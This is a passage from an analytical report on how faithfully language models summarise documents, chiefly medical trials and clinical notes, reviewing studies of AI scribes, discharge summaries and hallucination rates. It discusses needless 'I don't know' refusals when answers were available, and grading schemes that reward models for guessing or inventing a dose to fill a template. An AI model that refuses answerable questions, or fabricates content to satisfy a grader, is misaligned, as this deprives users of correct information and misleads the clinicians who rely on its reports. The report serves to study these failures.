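One of the medical abstracts reports a trial in patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Those given aspirin had significantly more blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots after such operations. The drugs, the operations and the direction of the comparison were correct, but the summary left out the 90-day limit and the reason for surgery.

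Strictly, the abstract does not entail that sentence. The trial's result could be correct even if aspirin worked just as well in patients who had a joint replaced after a fracture. The sentence is an extrinsic hallucination because the source neither supports nor contradicts the general claim.

An entailment model could easily miss this, because leaving out a detail usually keeps a statement true. For example, "a man in a red coat ran" entails "a man ran". But if the detail limits a claim about a whole group, the shortened claim may not follow. "All adults with mild asthma improved" does not entail "all adults with asthma improved". A model trained on many examples of the first kind may learn to treat shortening as safe. The error is also hard to spot because the shortened sentence contains no words that are missing from the source.

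Generics make the decision harder because their meaning is vague. "Children like sweets" can mean that some, most or all children do, and it stays true if a few don't. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements, and describes the interpretations as misaligned. An LLM judge might therefore accept "the drug reduces attacks" on a weaker reading than its human users would give it.

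Peters and Chin-Yee used human coders and did not run a detector on the summaries, so nobody knows how many would have passed. Their procedure suggests a more specific check, in which a checker records how widely each conclusion applies in the source and in the summary, then compares the two, instead of deciding whether the source supports a sentence. For medical trials, that record could include the patients, dose and duration as well as the tense.

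### Limiting the length

Users often ask for short summaries, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tested a length limit on Arabic texts from BBC news and Saudi privacy policies. Six models summarised 100 texts with no limit, and five of them did so again with a 50-word limit. Five LLM judges then classed each summary as accurate, inaccurate or not a summary.

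The share of "inaccurate" verdicts fell from 7.20% to 5.04%, which the researchers describe as a 30% improvement. The next table gives the number of these verdicts for the five models that wrote summaries under both conditions. Each judge assessed 500 summaries per condition.

| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 67 | 11 |
| Jais 70B | 89 | 91 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
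| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
| All five | 182 | 126 |

The entire fall comes from one judge, Llama. The other four together gave 115 "inaccurate" verdicts under each condition. Llama may have flagged real errors in the longer summaries that the others missed, or it may be more likely to mark long text as inaccurate. Human labels could settle this, but the study has none. One author informally checked about 100 outputs.

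The judges also disagreed about how common errors were. Without the limit, GPT-4o rejected 4 of the 500 summaries and Jais rejected 89. The reported significance test treats all five verdicts on a summary as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Alotaibi and colleagues accept that shorter summaries give a model fewer chances to make errors, but argue that this can't be the whole explanation because Jais became less faithful under the limit. However, the figures they cite, 15.67% and 18.2%, are the rates at which Jais rejected summaries as a judge, and Jais wrote no summaries under the limit. They make a similar mistake when they argue that short summaries can keep the essential information. They credit ALLaM with preserving 79.8% of the source's claims, but that is the average score ALLaM gave as a judge. ALLaM's own summaries averaged 46.5% across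 all the judges.

A length limit may still reduce errors per summary only because the summary makes fewer claims. In that case, the user gets less information and each claim is no more reliable.

### Permission to answer "I don't know"

A more specific instruction tells the model what to do when the source lacks the answer. Adlakha and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of instruction on four models, now obsolete, in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. The plain instruction asked the model to answer a question from the supplied passages. The strict one also told the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer and it could not infer the answer from them.

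They measured faithfulness as the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the passages, and correctness as the share of words in a reference answer that the model included. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over three sets of questions. The last column covers questions for which the search system had found the right passage, so the model should have answered.

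| Model | Faithfulness, plain | Faithfulness, strict | Correctness, plain | Correctness, strict | Needless "I don't know", strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 93.6 | 64.0 | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Alpaca | 80.1 | 77.8 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 44.7 | 42.1 |

The strict instruction raised the faithfulness scores of GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 and lowered Llama-2's by ten points. Much of this change comes from how faithfulness was scored. The researchers treated "I don't know" as if it were one of the passages, so a bare refusal scored 100%. If 35% of GPT-3.5's answers were bare refusals and the rest were as faithful as before, its average would rise to about 88%, which would account for roughly half of its gain. The actual share of refusals was probably higher, because the model had more reason to refuse when the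 right passage was missing. Llama-2 often explained why it wasn't answering, using words that weren't in the passages. It may have followed the instruction about as well as GPT-3.5 and scored lower because its refusals were more informative.

Adlakha and colleagues also gave the models passages that did not contain the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3.5 then declined to answer 98% of the time and Llama-2 almost as often. But when given only the correct passage, GPT-3.5 still declined 47% of the time and Llama-2 58%. Alpaca almost never declined in either case. The instruction strongly affected whether GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 answered, but both were poor at recognising when an answer was available, which a test with only irrelevant passages would not have shown.

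### Grading that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason why models might ignore permission to abstain. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, so developers who select and train models for high scores will favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues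 examined, including IFEval, gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the target, *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% confident would lose a point on average by answering, so it scores better by abstaining.

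*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that the incentive exists, but doesn't measure how much hallucination it causes in any model. There is some evidence that changing the reward helps. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments used several datasets, including one of mathematics problems, where the model has no document to check.

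### Templates that ask for missing information

In an ordinary summary, a model can abstain by leaving something out. If the asthma document doesn't give the drug's dose, a good summary doesn't mention it. A test that counts only unsupported statements, such as Vectara's leaderboard, doesn't penalise omissions, so the incentive is to write less rather than guess.

A template removes that option. Suppose a user wants the trial summarised under five headings: participants, duration, effect, dose and side effects. The document covers only the first three. The model can write "not stated" under the other two, or it can invent a plausible dose and a few mild side effects. Which does better depends on the grader:

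- A program that checks whether every field is filled in, and whether the dose contains a number, would pass the invented dose and fail "not stated". The incentive is stronger than in a quiz, because any number earns the mark.
- A judge that sees the request but not the document, as in the eligibility check in FACTS Grounding, can't tell whether "not stated" is correct or a way of avoiding work.
- A judge that sees the document can mark "not stated" as correct and the invented dose as wrong.

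The argument from grading doesn't apply in the last case, because it assumes that abstaining always scores zero, but here "not stated" is the right answer and earns full marks. The detector still has to be able to recognise such answers as correct. An entailment model might label "the document does not give the dose" as unsupported, because no sentence in the document states that the dose is missing. Llama-2 lost marks in a similar way for explaining its refusals.

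The model's uncertainty when summarising also differs from its uncertainty when recalling facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, models that have only been pretrained will get a minimum share of arbitrary facts wrong, because many such facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, for example, they would expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That limit doesn't apply to a dose printed in the document the model is summarising. If the document doesn't give the dose, the model only has to notice that, which should be easier than judging how well it remembers a birthday.

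The guessing argument also doesn't explain most of the errors in this report's examples. When a model writes 50% and the source gives 15%, the model had the correct figure and didn't need to guess. The closest parallel in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is a question about how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. The paper attributes this mainly to the model's limited ability to count letters, and notes that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, counted them correctly.

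Overgeneralisation may be closer to guessing, because a confident, broad conclusion can please a rater more than a qualified one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training encourages overgeneralisation for this reason. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about reward models that favour confidence and detail over accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but neither work isolates the effect of such training on summaries.

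Researchers could test the template problem directly by taking documents that state a dose and making copies with that sentence removed. Models would fill in the same template for both versions, with and without permission to write "not stated". Researchers would then measure how often a model invents a dose when the document has none, and how often it writes "not stated" when the dose is present. The results from Adlakha and colleagues suggest that permission could reduce invented doses but increase incorrect "not stated" answers.

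### What a request for faithfulness can do

An instruction is most likely to work when it specifies an action the model can already perform. The instruction "Reply 'I don't know' if the answer isn't there" greatly changed the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but it also eliminated many useful answers. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify an action, so the model has to determine what counts as an inaccuracy.

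For scientific summaries, a user could ask the model to name the patients, dose and duration and to report results in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add an instruction about tense automatically, but they did not test one. Tense alone wouldn't be enough, because a sentence like "The drug prevented asthma attacks" is in the past tense and still overstates the trial.

No prompt wording reliably makes a summary faithful. Vectara's newer prompt forbids outside knowledge and inference, but several leading models still had hallucination rates above 10% with it. A hospital or newspaper that adopts a new prompt should compare it with the old one on its own documents, and have people check for omissions and needless refusals as well as false statements. It should repeat the comparison when it changes models, because with the same accuracy prompt, the number of generalised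 summaries rose by 41 for DeepSeek and fell by 7 for Claude.

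## Expert reviews of medical summaries

A hallucination rate counts every false statement equally and ignores omissions. Doctors who review medical summaries can correct for both problems because they know which missing facts would have changed a patient's treatment and how much harm a false statement might do.

Few studies have fully used experts' knowledge. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report on medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. It also reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

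### Error types and severity

The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested the summarising step of an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In each of 18 experiments, they produced 25 notes from consultation transcripts, nearly all from mock visits to a family doctor. GPT-4 wrote the notes in almost every experiment.

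Two doctors, from a pool of 50, reviewed each note. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They then marked as an omission any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. Senior clinicians settled disagreements.

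| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A single hallucination was more likely to be major than a single omission (44% versus 17%), which supports Asgari and colleagues' conclusion that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. But there were nine times as many omissions, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The two percentages in the "errors" row don't show this because one is a share of transcript sentences and the other is a share of note sentences. A transcript had about 110 sentences, many of which no doctor would want in the record, while a note had about 29.

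The researchers also sorted the hallucinations into four types:

| Type | What the note does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds information that has no basis in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes up unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause for a condition that nobody stated | 20 |

Negations are intrinsic hallucinations, and most of the others are probably extrinsic. Asgari and colleagues worry most about negations, because someone who reads the note without the recording can't tell which version is right. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for other staff and the patient.

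For major errors, the team then estimated the risk with a method based on standards for medical devices. It combines how bad the consequence could be with how likely the error is, each rated on five levels. The consequences range from a brief minor injury to the deaths of several patients, and the likelihood from under 1% to over 90%. Twenty-five notes are too few to estimate the lower likelihood levels, because one faulty note is 4% of the sample, and an error that never appears in 25 notes could still occur in up to 11% of all notes (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

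### What changing the prompt did

The overall rate of 1.47% doesn't describe any one system. It includes prompts that the team tried and rejected, an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and one that started from a deliberately bad note. Individual prompts gave very different results, each over 25 notes:

| Experiment | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3: first structured prompt | 9, of which 4 major | 138, of which 24 major |
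| 5: list the facts first, then write the note | 54, of which 25 major | 235, of which 47 major |
| 8: revised template and style rules | 1 major, plus some minor | 84, of which 10 major |
| 6: note as structured data, first version | 4 | 191, of which 61 major |
| 11: note as structured data, final version | 3, of which 2 major | 54, none major |

The prompt given to GPT-4 in experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was a matter of life and death and had to be 100% accurate. Experiment 8 replaced the warning with more precise directions to list each drug with its dose and frequency, record important negative findings such as no fever, and write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. Omissions fell by 39%. This fits the evidence that instructions work best when they name an action, but Asgari and colleagues changed the template and the style rules together,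 so it is unclear what caused the improvement. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance. Compared with the company's original prompt, experiment 8 produced fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor.

In experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This made every kind of error more common. A likely reason is that a fact missing from the list can't reappear in the note, and a fact that has lost its context is easy to misuse. This experiment produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations.

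Asgari and colleagues write that their best prompts brought major errors below the rates in notes written by people. The human figures, about one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study and include minor errors. With minor omissions included, the model's notes averaged 3.4 omissions in experiment 8 and 2.2 in experiment 11. Both are still below four, but the earlier study used different reviewers and rules, and Asgari's team had refined its prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same small set of transcripts. In the team's own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

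Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, and one of them is its chief executive. Their paper states this but declares no competing interests. Tortus also circulates a reprint with a promotional cover that presents the company as the first supplier to publish and use such a safety system. Volunteer doctors labelled the notes for £5 per note, but the company's own clinicians made the final decisions. A hospital should want the result repeated by people with no commercial interest in it, although none of this shows that the labels are wrong.

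### One hundred emergency visits

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used real records from 100 randomly selected adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. All the patients went home or to a care facility afterwards. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each turn the doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary. They instructed both models to include nothing that wasn't in the note.

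Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions of relevant information. An "inaccuracy" was a statement that contradicted the note (an intrinsic hallucination), while "hallucination" referred only to added information that was not in the note (extrinsic). The residents agreed on over 90% of their initial judgements. The table gives percentages of summaries.

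| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 10 | 36 |
| At least one hallucination | 42 | 64 |
| At least one omission | 47 | 50 |
| No error of any kind | 33 | 10 |

A senior emergency physician then scored each of GPT-4's errors for the harm it might do, from 0 for none to 7 for possible death. The mean was 0.57. Multiplying each mean by the number of errors shows where the potential harm lay:

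| GPT-4's errors | Number in 100 summaries | Mean harm score | Total harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Hallucinations | 48 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Omissions | 64 | 0.67 | 43 |
| All | 122 | 0.57 | 70 |

Omissions made up about 60% of the total. Two of them scored 4, for possible permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a stroke, and the other left out a measurement of the pressure inside a patient's eye.

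The worst error was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the diagnosis was migraine. Software had removed part of the note to protect the patient's identity, and the model filled the gap. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations arose this way, and most of those wouldn't happen with an intact note. But doctors' notes also have gaps, and inventing a diagnosis to fill one is the same fault as inventing a dose to complete a template.

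Another 24 hallucinations concerned follow-up, such as appointments that nobody had arranged or advice about when to return to hospital. Williams and colleagues note that the advice was often appropriate for the patient's condition. When they excluded the redacted passages and the follow-up instructions, the share of summaries with no error rose from 33% to 47%. Some of the excluded errors could still cause harm, since a patient whose summary mentions a neurology appointment may wait for one that nobody arranged. Even appropriate advice broke the instruction to add nothing, and a doctor who signs the summary becomes responsible for advice they never gave.

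The low mean score is encouraging, but it reflects one physician's judgement of what might have happened, and the researchers decided only after the main analysis to collect the scores.

### How 1.47% and 42% can describe similar summaries

Most of the gap between the two published hallucination rates comes from the unit each study used. Asgari and colleagues reported the percentage of sentences with errors, while Williams and colleagues reported the percentage of summaries with at least one error. If 1.47% of sentences are wrong and errors are independent, a note with 29 sentences has a 35% chance of containing at least one. If no note had more than one error, 42% of notes would contain one.

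The two studies' results are even closer when errors are counted per document. GPT-4 made 0.48 hallucinations per emergency summary, compared with 0.42 per note in the other study. Asgari and colleagues counted contradictions as hallucinations, so a fair comparison should add the 10 inaccuracies to the emergency figure. It should also remove the 15 errors caused by redaction. That leaves 43 errors in 100 summaries, or 0.43 each. The match is partly luck, since the 0.42 figure averages good prompts with bad ones.

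The choice of model explains almost none of this gap, because both teams used June 2023 versions of GPT-4 at a temperature of 0. Model choice can matter a great deal in other comparisons, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same emergency notes.

For omissions, the definition makes the larger difference. The San Francisco reviewers found 0.64 per summary, while Asgari's reviewers found 3.8 per note. A reviewer who goes through a transcript line by line will list more omissions, many of them small, than one who asks whether the summary of a doctor's note lacks anything important. The doctor has also left the irrelevant parts of the conversation out of the note before the model summarises it.

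### Fewer errors but more expected harm

Suppose a hospital tests two AI scribes on 1,000 notes each. Scribe A makes 300 errors, of which 290 are small wrong details, such as the year of an old operation, and 10 are missing drug allergies. Scribe B makes 100 errors, of which 60 are small wrong details and 40 are missing drug allergies.

The expected harm is the sum, over the kinds of error, of

number of errors × chance that nobody corrects them × chance that an uncorrected one causes serious injury

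Suppose an uncorrected wrong detail causes a serious injury once in 10,000 cases and a missing allergy once in 50. Doctors who check the notes correct three-quarters of the wrong details, but only half of the missing allergies, because nothing on the page reminds them to look. (How often doctors catch such errors in practice is a separate question, for which there is evidence from hospitals.)

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
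|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 notes | 300 | 100 |
| Injuries expected from wrong details | 290 × 0.25 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.007 | 60 × 0.25 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.002 |
| Injuries expected from missing allergies | 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 | 40 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.4 |
| Total | about 0.11 | about 0.40 |

Scribe B makes a third as many errors as the other scribe but would injure nearly four times as many patients. A benchmark that counted only hallucinations would show an even larger lead for Scribe B, with 60 errors against 290.

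The average harm per error can also mislead. If Scribe A made another 300 trivial mistakes, its average would fall by almost half, but its patients would be no safer. The emergency study's mean of 0.57 is this kind of average, so the total per summary (0.70 points) is a better basis for comparing systems. Even the total treats a possible death as only seven times as bad as mild anxiety, because the scale ranks harms without measuring their size.

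The same reasoning helps a buyer choose between the two best prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested. Across 25 notes, experiment 8 produced one major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and experiment 11 produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Experiment 11 carries less expected harm unless a major hallucination is more than ten times as dangerous as a major omission, but a buyer who looked only at hallucinations would pick experiment 8. The choice is still uncertain because the counts are so small.

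Rare, severe errors are the hardest to measure, and they may cause most of the harm. If a scribe makes a fatal mistake in one note out of 1,000, a review of 100 notes has a 90% chance of finding none.

Automatic scores can cover far more summaries than experts can, but they usually don't measure how serious an error is. In *Faithful by Design*, Robert Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and scored them with an entailment model. When he added related research papers to the prompt, the average probability of entailment rose by 0.0125. The change is statistically significant, but it could mean that a few dangerous claims disappeared or that many harmless sentences moved slightly closer to the source's wording. One person also rated 51 of the summaries written without the added papers.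 Unsupported claims scored worst, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

### Comparisons with human writers

Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, so a hospital needs to know whether the software does better or worse than its staff. Studies comparing the two have had conflicting results.

In a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers for the US Veterans Health Administration. The human note-takers included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine. Both groups worked from audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. According to NEJM Clinician, all 11 AI scribes and three of the human note-takers wrote a note for each visit, and six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it.

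The raters scored each note on ten qualities, with up to five points for each and a maximum of 50. HealthDay (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a visit about acute low back pain, where people averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3. Across all cases, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness (by 1.23 points out of five), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). They also scored lower on accuracy, according to The Hospitalist, but by less than on those three qualities. That fits the other reviews, in which omissions outnumbered false statements.

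The test covered transcription as well as summarisation. Two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. A press report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) identifies the back pain visit as the noisy one. A scribe that transcribes a word incorrectly can produce a wrong note even if its summary is faithful to its own transcript. The study is therefore better evidence of the quality of the notes a clinic would receive than of how faithful the underlying language models are. It also averages over 11 products from undisclosed vendors, so a buyer can't tell whether one of them matched the human notes or whether a few very poor ones pulled the average down. The researchers advise clinicians to treat the output as a draft to review and edit.

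Models have done better when the source was already in writing. At Stony Brook University, hospital doctors compared discharge summaries by GPT-4o with ones physicians had written for the same kind of patient. *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the model's summaries were significantly better in quality, readability and conciseness, and comparable in factuality and completeness.

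*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes a larger blinded comparison in San Francisco, in which 22 senior physicians reviewed physician-written and model-generated summaries of 100 hospital stays. They rated the two about equally and had no overall preference. The model's summaries were more likely to contain errors, though the harm scores were low.

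The human writers also worked under different conditions. In the hospital studies, doctors had written their summaries during ordinary work, probably in a hurry, while in the veterans' study, people wrote notes specifically for the comparison. A doctor who treated the patient may remember a true detail that isn't in the records, and a reviewer who has only the records could mark it as a hallucination. Journalists had a similar disadvantage in the study of BBC summaries.

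Newer models appear to have reduced invented content more than omissions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compares records of a senior physician's first ward round for patients with acute poisoning. The table gives the average number of errors per record.

| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
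| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models fabricated about as often as the doctors did, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference in total errors. These records also require clinical judgement, such as scoring how severe the poisoning is, so some of the inaccuracies may be errors in assessment rather than in summarising.

### Ontario's approved scribes

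In Ontario, a government agency found serious errors in AI scribes and approved them anyway. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of scribes that health-care providers could buy. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. All 20 of the products that it went on to approve had made errors:

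- Nine invented information. Some notes added a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, which nobody had discussed.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

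These figures are percentages of products, not notes, so "45% hallucinated" means that 45% of products invented something in at least one of their two notes. If every product had the same independent chance of hallucinating in each note, that chance would be about 26%. The true rate per note could be very different, because two recordings are a tiny sample and the products' errors on them were probably not independent. Twelve products may have got the drug wrong because its name was hard to hear in that recording, or because several vendors use the same speech recognition software.

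The test may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario warns that a vendor could have run a recording through its product several times and submitted the best note.

The errors had little effect on approval because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. The 20 approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. The scoring also gave no separate weight to the severity of an error, although recording the wrong drug poses a very different risk from omitting a detail of family history.

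The province's guidelines tell doctors to review every note, but Supply Ontario didn't require the software to make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended adding this confirmation, setting minimum scores for accuracy and having vendors demonstrate their products live. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reported in August that the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations. Clinicians in Ontario can still buy scribes that aren't on the approved list, and those scribes may not have gone through even these two tests.

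## Evidence from systems in use in hospitals, news, law and government

Ontario's guidelines rely on doctors to correct an AI scribe's notes before anyone acts on them, so the record that a patient's next doctor reads is the work of both the model and the reviewing doctor. A study of a tool in everyday use can measure the model's draft, the doctor's corrections or the signed record, and the same tool can look safe by one measure and poor by another.

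### The Stanford pilot

From August to October 2025, 11 physicians on one inpatient unit at Stanford Health Care received nightly drafts of their patients' hospital courses. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. Writing a whole discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford (2026). The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

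*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes the tool, MedAgentBrief, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the other notes in date order, adds what seems important and tags each new statement with the note it came from. In a final pass it looks for unsupported claims, and the software turns the tags into citations that a doctor can follow.

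The system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used some of the AI text in 219 discharges (57%) and gave safety feedback on 100 unedited drafts:

| Physicians' verdict | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Contains an omission | 25 |
| Contains an inaccuracy | 20 |
| Contains a hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |

Two investigators reviewed the draft in the last row and decided that it posed no risk, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

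The 2% figure probably reflects some real improvement on the 42% that two residents found in GPT-4's emergency summaries in San Francisco, since the model is newer and the tool checks its own claims. But both studies counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. If an inaccuracy at Stanford was a statement that contradicted the record, then between 20% and 22% of the drafts contained a hallucination in the sense used here. The San Francisco residents were also assigned to check every summary for errors, whereas the Stanford physicians gave feedback while caring for patients.

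The 100 drafts were also not a random sample. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If, hypothetically, 20% of used drafts and 50% of unused ones had an omission, the rate over all 384 discharges would be about 33%, but a sample with Stanford's mix of used and unused drafts would show about 24%. Nobody knows whether the unused drafts were worse, and some physicians may have forgotten to open the email.

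According to the study, as quoted by TechTarget, some drafts omitted discharge plans for stable long-term conditions, some gave too little emphasis to details that mattered, and some did not fully convey doubt about the diagnosis. The last problem resembles overstated conclusions in summaries of scientific papers, because a reader who doesn't know that the doctors were unsure will take the diagnosis as settled. The study describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", but the researchers learned of them from the physicians' feedback, so the 25% would not include any omission that the physician also overlooked.

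Physicians' impressions in this pilot may be unreliable. More than 65% thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. In the hospital's software logs, median time fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. People who misjudge their own time by this much may also misjudge how many errors they spotted. Burnout scores fell significantly, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they rose for two of the ten physicians who answered, and the study had no comparison group.

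### A summary of 6% of the notes

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, a commercial tool built into the record system of a group of seven hospitals. Their results look much worse. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters and drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes.

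The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into small units, similar to the claims in earlier sections, and labels each one. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its labels with physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

Yesil Science calls the flagged units "fabricated", which goes beyond the evidence. The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units, so it disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the detector performed equally well elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be about 9%. If all nine were misses, it would be about 15%. A program that flagged nothing would have scored about 88% if 12% of those units were hallucinated, so the agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds. Five summaries are too few to show how well the detector works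 across different patients, and seven errors per summary is more than ten times what the residents in San Francisco found. Either the summarisation tool is far less faithful than GPT-4 was on emergency notes, or the detector flags many things that a doctor would accept.

The 5.8% may matter more than the hallucination rate. A tool that reads only a few notes can summarise them faithfully and still miss an operation described in another. One Epic chart-summary tool reads at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to a trial registration reproduced on the website Syfrah. It picks recent notes by default, but a clinician can choose others. The character limit is roughly 4,000 words, or about five notes of the length used in the San Francisco study. A patient who has been ill for years has hundreds of notes. However, doctors often copy old information into new notes, so leaving out 94%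 of the notes doesn't mean losing 94% of the information.

The tool was also inconsistent. In 385 pairs of summaries that it generated from the same material, only 37.9% of the pairs matched in meaning. A doctor who checks one version has therefore not checked the one a colleague will see if the tool generates the summary again. A hospital that tests each patient's summary only once could also miss errors that appear in only some versions.

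In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science takes the second figure as a sign of mistrust, but it could just as well be worrying that nearly half were willing to do little checking, given how often the detector flagged the tool's output.

### What reviewers catch

Doctors' willingness to sign a summary is weak evidence that it is correct, because they can object only to the faults they notice. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays in which GPT-4o-mini wrote half the summaries and clinicians wrote the rest. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which were which, approved 92% of the model's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. The doctors also rated the summaries for accuracy and potential for harm.

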